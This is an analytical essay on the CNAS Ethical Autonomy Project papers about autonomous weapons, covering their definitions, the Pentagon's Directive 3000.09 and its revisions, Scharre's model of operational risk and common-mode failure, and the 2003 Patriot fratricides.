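# The CNAS Ethical Autonomy Project papers on autonomous weapons, 2015–2016

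## The project and its definition of an autonomous weapon

The Ethical Autonomy Project studied weapons that choose their own targets. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank for defence and foreign policy, ran it with support from the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation. The member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first talks on such weapons in May 2014. By then, activists from 54 non-governmental organisations had launched a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

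Three papers set out the project's argument. Paul Scharre, who directed a CNAS programme on future warfare, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote two of them together. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), they wanted to settle what an autonomous weapon is before the debate over law and ethics went further. They followed it in March 2015 with a primer on "meaningful human control", a standard that campaigners had proposed for the use of force. Scharre alone wrote *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (February 2016), on what happens when such a weapon fails. CNAS also planned a final report for late 2015, but it is unclear whether it published one.

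Scharre worked at the Pentagon from 2008 to 2013 and led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in November 2012. In a 2014 post on the legal site Just Security, he described his part more modestly, disclosing that he had "played a role in shaping" the policy. The 2015 paper therefore partly defends a definition that Scharre had helped to write, although it departs from that definition in important ways.

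### Three dimensions of autonomy

Scharre and Horowitz start by defining autonomy broadly, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. This definition includes anti-lock brakes. Engineers had tried to sort machines by "levels of autonomy", but their scales rarely matched, and in 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, gave up on levels. Scharre and Horowitz propose three independent scales instead.

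One dimension of autonomy is the relationship between human and machine: the machine may stop and wait for a person, run while a person watches, or run with nobody able to step in. The second is the machine's complexity, which ranges from a mechanical thermostat through rule-based software to systems that learn, whose behaviour nobody can predict directly from the code. The third is the function the machine performs. A toaster and a mine are alike in the first two dimensions, since each runs on a simple mechanical switch with no human in the loop once someone has set it going. The mine is more dangerous because it performs a different function.

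Because the authors separate these scales, they can argue that a weapon is not autonomous just because it is more intelligent. A missile with excellent target recognition may still strike only targets a person chose, while a fairly simple device may select its own. In their view, calling a weapon "autonomous" means little without naming the function it performs autonomously, and they define autonomous weapons by the function of selecting and engaging specific targets.

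### In, on and out of the loop

For that one function they sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of decision and action.

With a human in the loop, a person decides which target, or which specific group of targets, the weapon will attack. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of the German Zaunkönig (Wren) torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine crew found a ship and fired at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of the ship's propeller. This corrected the crew's aim at a ship they had already chosen. Scharre and Horowitz put nearly all modern guided weapons in this class.

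With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses targets and fires by pre-set rules while a person watches and can stop it. Defences against incoming missiles and rockets work this way because an attack may leave no time to approve each shot. Examples include the American Aegis and Patriot systems, the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Arena system for tanks. The project counts at least 30 countries that use such a system or are developing one. Elsewhere it says that 30 countries "operate" or "have" them, which slightly overstates its own evidence, since its appendix lists South Africa only as the developer of a vehicle defence due in 2015. But the appendix is a selection, and it lists 25 navies as users of the American Phalanx gun alone, so the true figure could easily have been higher.

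These systems had a narrow role, protecting bases and vehicles with people in them. They fired at objects, not people, and their operators were close enough to cut the power. Even so, the authors concede that an operator may intervene too late to stop a wrong engagement and only be able to prevent the next one. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had gone further in a 2013 report that they reprint in part. He warned that machines often make decisions in nanoseconds, so a supervisor with a nominal veto may in practice be out of the loop.

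When a human is out of the loop, no one chooses the specific target or can stop the attack. Scharre and Horowitz found very few such weapons. One is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar that meets its criteria. Another is the PMK-2, a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes.

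They exclude ordinary mines because they consider them simple, predictable and fixed in place. The exclusion makes practical sense, but it does not follow from their own test, since nobody has decided which ship or soldier will set off a mine.

### Moving the decision to the human

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was written to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the Pentagon's term for force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The CNAS definitions follow the directive closely, with seemingly small changes.

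| Class | Directive 3000.09 (2012) | Scharre and Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" | Once activated, is "intended to select and engage targets" that no human has specifically decided to engage |
| Human-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | An autonomous weapon whose operators can monitor it and halt it if necessary |
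| Semi-autonomous | Once activated, is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that a human operator has selected | Automates one or more targeting functions, but is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups "that a human has decided are to be engaged" |

In the directive, the weapon selects targets, and the glossary defines selection as a determination that a target "is to be engaged". Read literally, this means that a torpedo's microphone makes determinations. Scharre and Horowitz also use the verb "select" for the weapon, but their definition depends on whether a human has decided on the particular target. They did not want to apply the word "decision" to a machine because that "could raise murky issues of machine intelligence and free will". Anyone using their definition has to ask what the person knew and chose at launch, and that question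 can be answered.

Scharre and Horowitz also fix a flaw in the directive's definitions, though they do not discuss it. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets on its own, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it only for targets a person has chosen. A weapon that can select its own targets, but is issued to troops with orders never to use it that way, fits both definitions. Scharre and Horowitz remove the overlap by writing "intended" into both. The drawback is that a weapon's class now depends on its users' intentions, which a foreign inspector cannot determine by examining the hardware.

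CNAS weakened the directive's definition of the supervised class. The directive required that operators be able to act before the damage became unacceptable. Under the CNAS definition, a human need only monitor the weapon and be able to switch it off, which fits CNAS's admission that the human may be too late.

### Does a homing missile select its target?

The dispute over these definitions centered on missiles that lock on after launch. Scharre and Horowitz themselves describe the case fairly. A fighter pilot shoots at aircraft that are too far away to see but that a computer has detected by radar. The pilot has judged them hostile from their altitude, speed and identification signals. The missile may carry no data on any particular aircraft. It flies to a point in the sky, turns on its seeker and attacks whatever meets its parameters. The objection is that if the missile picks out that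 object, it has selected a target, which would mean that most modern air forces already have autonomous weapons in service.

The authors attribute this reading to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who had published a reply to them in December 2014, and to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who wrote "The Killer Robots Are Here". They answer that a homing missile has a narrow field of view and a short flight. An anti-radar missile flies for minutes, while a Harpy flies for hours. A pilot who fires a homing missile without a known target in front of the seeker will almost certainly waste it, so the pilot has to choose a target first. They add that if homing weapons counted as autonomous, autonomous weapons would be some seventy years old and the debate "a lot of fuss for nothing".

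That last argument is weak, because Crootof could accept the premise. Old weapons can still be autonomous and might still need rules. The argument from time and area is better, but it establishes only a difference of degree. Flight time and search area are continuous, and Scharre and Horowitz grant that a loitering munition's seeker and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. The directive's text on homing missiles is also probabilistic, since crews should use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only chosen targets are in view when the seeker activates.

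The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, where there is one, depends on the decision to launch. Scharre's 2014 post explains this more clearly than the joint 2015 paper, using the example of the American sensor fuzed weapon, which scatters small heat-seeking charges over a group of tanks. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the pilot has seen the tanks, but if the pilot dropped it blindly, Scharre wrote, it "would be selecting its own targets". The 2015 paper says instead that a blind drop would be useless. That is true of this weapon but will not be true of one that can stay in the air for an hour.

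Even the launch decision becomes less clear when a human may choose a group of targets. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones search for them one by one. The definitions clearly separate the Wren from the Harpy, but they do not settle whether these drones are still attacking a group that a human chose.

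### The argument that a ban was premature

Scharre and Horowitz praised activists for raising the issue but, given the confusion over terms, thought that calling for a legally binding ban before understanding what the weapons are was "putting the cart before the horse". They feared that loosely drafted rules would outlaw guided weapons that armies had used for decades and that, in their view, had reduced civilian deaths.

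They also complained that the campaigners had never said clearly what they wanted to ban. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition, which it says "essentially mirrors" those of other bodies, including Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign. The appendix also reprints Human Rights Watch's three classes from 2012: human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

The campaigners wanted a ban early, and the heading of a Human Rights Watch release from that year urged one "Before It's Too Late". A preventive ban has to come before armies depend on the weapon, and so probably before every term is precisely defined. The campaigners also did not trust national policy to fill the gap. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called for a treaty and noted that the Pentagon's directive does not bind the CIA, which has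 been actively involved in using armed drones. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's refusal to let its products be used for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

Eleven years after the CNAS paper, there is still no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Scharre and Horowitz were right that the definition is hard, but their advice to agree on terms before negotiating now looks worse, because states that follow it may wait indefinitely.

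### What existed then and what exists now

The authors wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist today", whatever the definition. Under their own definition, this was true only if supervised autonomous weapons were excluded, and 30 countries had these or were building them. They called these systems a "notable exception" in a footnote. The claim cannot count as a finding, because they used it as a starting point for choosing a definition and ruled out any that would include many existing weapons.

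Their second factual claim, that the Harpy appeared to be the only operational loitering munition, uses the term narrowly to mean a weapon that goes to an area and finds its own target. Most people now also use it for small drones that an operator steers to a target, such as the Switchblade, which American troops had used in Afghanistan before 2015. In the narrow sense the claim was close to right, though they mention reports of a Chinese copy of the Harpy. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute still found loitering weapons to be the only offensive type known to acquire and engage targets autonomously.

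The evidence since then is less clear than either side's headlines suggest. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted on their own, which the manufacturer disputes. In February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. According to Just Security, it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

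Specialists disagree even about the V2U. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest. Later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The V2U can probably do the whole sequence some of the time, but how often it does so unaided is not public.

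Weapons' capabilities have changed more clearly than their confirmed use. The Altius drones of the American firm Anduril can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still approve each attack. Such a drone is at least arguably autonomous under the directive, which asks only what a weapon can do. It is semi-autonomous under the CNAS definition, which depends on what the weapon is intended to do, though a change of orders or software settings could make it autonomous. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were "not yet in widespread development", and that senior US officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country had any.

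### The directive since 2012

The Pentagon made a minor change to the directive in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. Horowitz, by then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, was in charge of the rewrite, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted at the time, but the new text does not include the wording that he and Scharre had proposed. It still defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator, though it changes "a human operator" to "an operator", as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows. It also changes "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised" and keeps the overlap between what a weapon can do and what its users intend.

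The rest of the revision was mostly procedural. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials and a new working group but no major new limits. The directive never banned autonomous weapons or required a human in the loop. A covered weapon needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. Mines and cyber weapons are exempt. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Either the services had proposed no autonomous weapons outside the exemptions, or the semi-autonomous class was broad enough to include the weapons they wanted.

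On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision risked friendly fire and civilian deaths, and could lead the United States to lose its bases abroad, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Bondar and Mande want the definition widened to include the software that picks targets and directs the drones, wherever it runs. The Just Security article calls for a statement of how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, which is closer to the old CNAS problem.

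The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the senior review as it stands in the 2023 version, with one check before development and another before fielding.

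## How much damage a failing weapon can do

The Department of Defense says its directive is meant to minimise both the "probability and consequences" of failures. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) divides risk the same way and compares the risk of an autonomous weapon with that of a similar semi-autonomous one.

He assumed that the weapon works properly under most conditions and that its attacks are then lawful. He thought this was already realistic in a few settings without civilians, such as undersea warfare, if the users kept the weapon within tight limits of time and space. He also set aside law, morality and accountability, and asked only what makes human control effective. Narrowing the question this way strengthens his argument, because even someone who expects machines to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do still has to answer it.

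### From failure to damage

In Scharre's view, operators have effective control if they can predict how a system will behave where they are using it, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it goes wrong. A failure is any behaviour that departs from what the operator intended, even if nothing has broken down, so a torpedo that follows its code perfectly has still failed if it sinks a ship the operator meant to spare.

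Risk combines the probability of such a failure in a given environment with the system's damage potential, meaning the harm it could do before it stops or a human corrects it.

The damage a failing weapon can do depends first on what Scharre calls inherent hazard, the harm that could follow if the system does its task wrongly. This hazard varies with the task and the surroundings. A driverless car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars.

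The next factor is how long it takes to correct a failure. A human in the loop can halt the system after one mistake. A human on the loop needs time to notice the problem and work out what to do, and the signals take time to travel. With the human out of the loop, the system runs until its task is over. A steering wheel in a slow driverless car may give an attentive passenger real control, but at highway speed in dense traffic it is, in Scharre's words, "merely the illusion of control".

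The damage a failing weapon can do before its operators stop it depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Scharre gives no formula, but his factors imply that the number of wrong attacks is at most the rate of attack multiplied by the time needed to stop the weapon, and cannot exceed the ammunition on board. A weapon that fires once a minute and takes ten minutes to stop could make ten wrong attacks, or four if it carries only four missiles.

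### The same fault in four weapons

Scharre applies the model to four weapons that attack enemy radars. The American HARM homing missile and the Israeli Harpy already exist. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base, and one of them needs human approval for each strike. All four could use the same seeker and targeting software. He then supposes that the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

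| Weapon | What the human decides | Time in the air | Most wrong targets for one weapon | How a human can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | To fire at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One | Fire no more missiles |
| Harpy | To attack radars somewhere in an area | Over 2.5 hours | One | Launch no more, though those in the air may be beyond recall |
| Drone that needs approval | To strike each particular radar | Long enough to search a wide area | One for each approval | Refuse the next approval |
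| Drone that needs no approval | To send it out | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles can hit | None until it runs out of ammunition or returns |

With the HARM, the fault matters only if a wrong object is in view during the short time the seeker is on. A Harpy with the same warhead has hours to come across one. The two drones make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether a human approves each strike. If the drone that needs approval selects a friendly radar, the controller can refuse. Even if the controller misses the error, only one missile is fired at the wrong target before the controller decides again.

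Autonomy does not explain all the differences in the table. No human approves the targets of either the Harpy or the autonomous drone, but the drone is more dangerous because it carries more missiles and can fly further. A single Harpy can also do less harm than a semi-autonomous drone whose controller approves every target. Scharre assumes that controllers have enough information to judge, such as an image of the target and its surroundings, and do not approve by rote. He calls higher damage potential "intrinsic" to autonomous weapons, but only in comparison with an equivalent semi-autonomous weapon, so a small autonomous weapon may well be safer than a large semi-autonomous one.

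A pilot who fires a HARM knows roughly which radar it will hit and can consider whether there are homes nearby, while a crew launching a Harpy can judge only whether it is generally acceptable to attack radars in that area.

A Harpy cannot return, so launching it is already a decision to use force. A commander could, however, send a recoverable autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting had begun. If the drone found and destroyed a real enemy radar, it could start a war that nobody had ordered, even though its seeker had worked perfectly.

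A failing weapon can do harm without hitting anything. Scharre credits John Borrie, of the UN's disarmament research institute, with the example of an armed machine that no longer responds to commands. Its own side would have to stay out of the area, as if it were an accidental minefield.

### When a whole fleet shares the fault

Weapons of the same type usually run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. Scharre therefore tells militaries to add up the damage that every such weapon in operation could do. His worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. He argues that people judge the same situation differently, so thousands of them are very unlikely to all make the same mistake.

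Suppose an army has 100 autonomous weapons and each has a 1% chance of failing during a campaign. On average, one will fail.

If the failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that no weapon fails and a 37% chance that exactly one does. The chance that ten or more fail is less than one in ten million, and the chance that all 100 fail is 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

If all failures instead come from one shared flaw, either every weapon fails or none does. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The average is still one failure, but there is now a 99% chance that no weapon fails and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

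The shared flaw makes the fleet more dangerous only if 100 failures at once are more than 100 times as bad as one. In war they may well be. An army can recover from shooting down one of its own aircraft, but 100 simultaneous attacks on its own forces could lose it a battle. In a crisis, 100 unplanned attacks across a border could convince the other side that war had begun.

Real fleets probably lie between these two cases. Weapons that share a flaw will all fail together only if they all meet the condition that triggers it. If an unusual radar signal causes an error in the Harpy's software, for example, only the Harpies that detect that signal will malfunction. Hacking is more worrying because an enemy who finds the flaw may be able to trigger it everywhere at once.

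Scharre may also rely too much on human diversity, since people who judge differently can still act on the same false information. *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 report by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes such a case in Nasiriyah, Iraq, in March 2003. American A-10 pilots heard that there were no friendly forces north of a bridge, but a company of US Marines had already crossed it. The aircraft made at least eight attacks, and American fire killed at least ten Marines in the roughly 20 minutes before anyone realised the mistake. Humans were in the loop throughout. But the error stayed in one place, and the attacks stopped once people understood what was happening, which fits Scharre's wider claim that humans limit damage even when they fail to prevent it.

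### Why a small error rate can mislead

Scharre also warns that a low error rate can sound safer than it is. Officials would probably reject a weapon with a 1-in-10 chance of fratricide, but they might accept one with a chance of 1 in 10,000, especially if tests had confirmed the figure. The expected number of fratricides is that chance multiplied by the number of times the weapon encounters friendly forces. The Defense Science Board said that Patriot missile batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A 1-in-10,000 chance would produce about 100 fratricides for every million encounters.

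The arithmetic is correct, but the error rate is hypothetical and much worse than the Patriot's. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in that invasion out of millions of possible observations, a rate of about one in a million or less. A total in the hundreds also assumes that commanders keep using the weapon after the first dozen incidents. Commanders would have time to withdraw it if the errors came one by one over several weeks, but not if a shared fault struck the whole fleet within an hour, so common-mode failure is still the more serious danger.

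### When the link to the operator breaks

A human can supervise a weapon only while the communications link between them works, and enemies will try to jam that link. Designers must therefore decide in advance what the weapon will do when it is cut off. Scharre describes three settings for uncrewed vehicles.

- **Fail-safe:** the vehicle attacks only targets that a human has already approved. It may defend itself by jamming or other non-lethal means.
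- **Fail-dangerous:** the vehicle still attacks only approved targets, but it may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
- **Fail-deadly:** the vehicle may also attack new targets that it finds by itself.

Even with the fail-safe setting, the vehicle can still strike the targets on its list, as a cruise missile does. With the fail-deadly setting, an enemy can turn a supervised weapon into a fully autonomous one by jamming it. Scharre grants that this setting may sometimes carry less overall risk for friendly forces. One such case is presumably when a disarmed vehicle would leave them exposed.

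The Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets if they lost communications, which is close to fail-safe. The 2023 version moved slightly towards fail-dangerous. As Breaking Defense reported, it exempts from senior review some weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, though not against people. But the exemption covers weapons that an operator supervises, while Scharre's fail-dangerous setting applies after communications are lost.

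Scharre calls it "a strange choice" to cut a weapon's communications link deliberately to keep hackers from using it. This would make a break-in somewhat less likely, though malware could still get in during maintenance. But if a break-in succeeded, nobody could stop the weapon.

### What militaries would gain

Scharre weighs these dangers against the weapons' military value. He considers that value clear only for supervised defences against missiles and rockets, and "less clear" for full autonomy. Full autonomy would help most if a vehicle lost all contact with its controllers, but he expects capable militaries to keep short-range links that resist jamming. A human in a nearby aircraft could use these links to approve attacks by drones flying ahead. Scharre sees some use for limited autonomous self-defence when even those links fail, but is unsure that militaries need autonomous weapons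 for attack.

He calls the military value of autonomous weapons against people "questionable, at best". Attackers on foot are so much slower than missiles that a defender loses little by waiting for a human's approval, and machine guns made massed infantry charges ineffective long ago. He also expects radars, launchers and aircraft to be the most useful targets where communications are jammed.

Later events have made his doubts about the value of autonomous weapons for attack less convincing. Russia's V2U, if it is as autonomous as reported, suggests that at least one military sees more value in them than he did. His argument about targeting people deals mainly with defending a position and hardly considers small drones that hunt individual soldiers, as the Kargu-2 may have done in Libya. But an army may want a weapon even if its benefits don't outweigh its risks, and he thought the military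 need would have to be "quite high" to justify such weapons.

### How likely is any of this?

Scharre shows that a failing autonomous weapon could do more damage than an equivalent semi-autonomous one. He does not estimate how often either would fail, and he concedes that the autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. If it failed a tenth as often, its average failure would have to do more than ten times as much damage for it to do more damage overall. He therefore bases his claim that autonomous weapons carry a "qualitatively different level of risk" only on how much damage a failure could do.

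He would probably reply that nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably. After the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but equally a reason to doubt anyone who is sure the risk is high.

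Some of the press coverage said how likely the weapons were to fail, which Scharre had not. Markoff's New York Times story, *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* (2016), opened by saying that the weapons "could be uncontrollable" in the real world. Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think* changed this to "would likely be uncontrollable" and said the answer was "to always keep humans 'in the loop'". Scharre had made neither claim, and he accepted defences that fire without waiting for approval. Gizmodo quoted his passage on mass fratricide at length and noted that militaries could reduce the risks and that the weapons might have benefits, but it left out his concession that they might fail less often. Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea for How We Can Avoid a Robopocalypse* was calmer than its headline and presented the weapons as something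 to consider carefully.

By contrast, Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, another CNA paper, judged that the dangers people commonly fear from military AI pose a low real risk, measured in civilian deaths and fratricide. He thought some of these fears assume a machine with human-like general intelligence, which is at best far off, and others ignore the larger process around a weapon, including planning, testing, training and rules of engagement. His main evidence comes from Afghanistan, where the NATO-led force killed or injured fewer civilians after it began making more of its critical decisions before the shooting started. For instance, it studied normal civilian life in an area and positioned snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer air strikes.

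This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a weapon operating without any human planning, but a weaker one to Scharre, whose report Lewis does not discuss. Lewis examines the fears that AI will destroy humanity, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He does not examine mass fratricide, and he gives no figure for "low".

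Most of the larger process also takes place before launch. Planners can choose a place with no civilians, load fewer missiles or send out fewer weapons at once, all of which reduce damage potential in Scharre's model. But they cannot call back a Harpy that is out of reach. Lewis himself lists having no human to override problems as a risk. He adds that troops normally catch many of one another's mistakes by talking, which a weapon that is out of contact cannot do.

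CNA proposed that states measure how often autonomous weapons fail by comparing how often they and other weapons hit the wrong target. The human record is poor, since friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003. The comparison could show whether autonomous weapons make fewer everyday mistakes, but it would probably miss a rare failure of a whole fleet. In the hypothetical example of 100 weapons with one shared flaw, the weapons would have a perfect safety record in 99 campaigns out of 100.

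## Why failures happen and why testing cannot remove them

Scharre argues that no amount of testing could reduce the failure rate of autonomous weapons to zero, though he doesn't say what the rate is. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some systems are so complex and tightly linked that they will eventually have an accident nobody foresaw. Perrow called these "normal accidents". Scharre's main military example is the pair of Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003.

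### Where the faults come from

Some failures start with a mistake in the code. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, and even at those lower rates, 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reportedly eliminated errors from the space shuttle's software, but that was only about 500,000 lines and took teams of engineers to check.

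Many coding errors never matter, but parts that work separately may fail when combined, which is a harder problem. A system with 30 on-off settings has more than a billion possible combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. The office of the US Air Force's chief scientist wrote in 2015 that autonomous software has "simply too many possible states" to test.

Testing only a sample of cases finds common faults but easily misses rare ones. To be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, they need about three million. The trials must also resemble the war in which soldiers will use the weapon, and nobody knows in advance what that war will be like.

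Even a familiar feature of the world can cause a failure. When eight F-22 fighters first flew across the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down at the international date line. The designers knew about the date line, but their tests had not shown how it would affect the software.

Complexity also makes a machine harder for its operators to understand. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots realised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misunderstood what it was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre partly blames confusing displays and automation whose workings the pilots could not see.

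Scharre thought neural networks, which learn from examples, would make this worse. In a 2015 experiment, image classifiers identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The strangeness of the errors worried him more than their number, because operators cannot plan around mistakes that no human would make. Classifiers are now much more accurate on ordinary images, but people can still design images that fool them, and accuracy often drops when conditions differ from those in the training data. Both problems are likely to occur on a battlefield.

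### Three Mile Island

Scharre explains Perrow's theory through the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but their water could not get through because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened. The valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and its indicator light failed.

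All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one, and some of their actions in the meantime were wrong. Perrow argued that they could not have known better. Each fault was minor, but the faults interacted in a way nobody had expected, and the parts were so tightly coupled that the operators had no time to work out what was happening. The plant's engineers contained the accident without any deaths, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

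John Borrie of the UN institute UNIDIR applied this theory to autonomous weapons before Scharre did, in an October 2014 talk on catastrophic accidents and "meaningful human control" that Scharre cites. UNIDIR developed the same argument in a 2016 paper on accidents with increasingly autonomous weapons.

### The British Tornado

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. Scharre consulted him for the 2016 report and wrote the preface to *Patriot Wars*, which CNAS published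 in the same series, so Hawley's paper is not a fully independent check on Scharre.

According to the more independent British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the first shootdown happened at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a day earlier than Scharre says. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

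The inquiry found several causes. Programmers had based the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many models in use worldwide, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

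Scharre describes this as the failure of three "separate, independent systems": the computer's identification, the IFF and the human. But the Ministry of Defence account shows that they were not independent. The computer treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a missile, and a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the mistake. The crew then relied on the computer, as they had been trained to do.

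Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will all fail together once in a million times if their failures are independent, but closer to once in 100 if the first failure brings down the other two. The Tornado case is therefore a better example of tight coupling than Scharre's version of it suggests. It also shows the limits of checking code against its specification, because the computer applied its rules correctly but the rules were wrong for Iraq.

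### The American Hornet

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, probably because of electromagnetic interference between radars, a Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

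There was no ballistic missile to find, and the interceptor's seeker apparently locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, whose pilot died. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged the officer in hindsight, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

Scharre later writes that humans were "in the loop" for both shootdowns. This contradicts his account of the Hornet shootdown, in which the battery fired without waiting for approval of the target. The human was on the loop by the definitions he wrote with Horowitz. The Tornado case is less clear, because he says the battery needed approval for each shot, while the Defense Science Board (2005) calls the Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". The British finding that the crew launched the missile fits Scharre's account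 better.

### Two shootdowns in eleven engagements

The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were fratricides. The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16 and the F-16 destroyed the radar. The Board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so.

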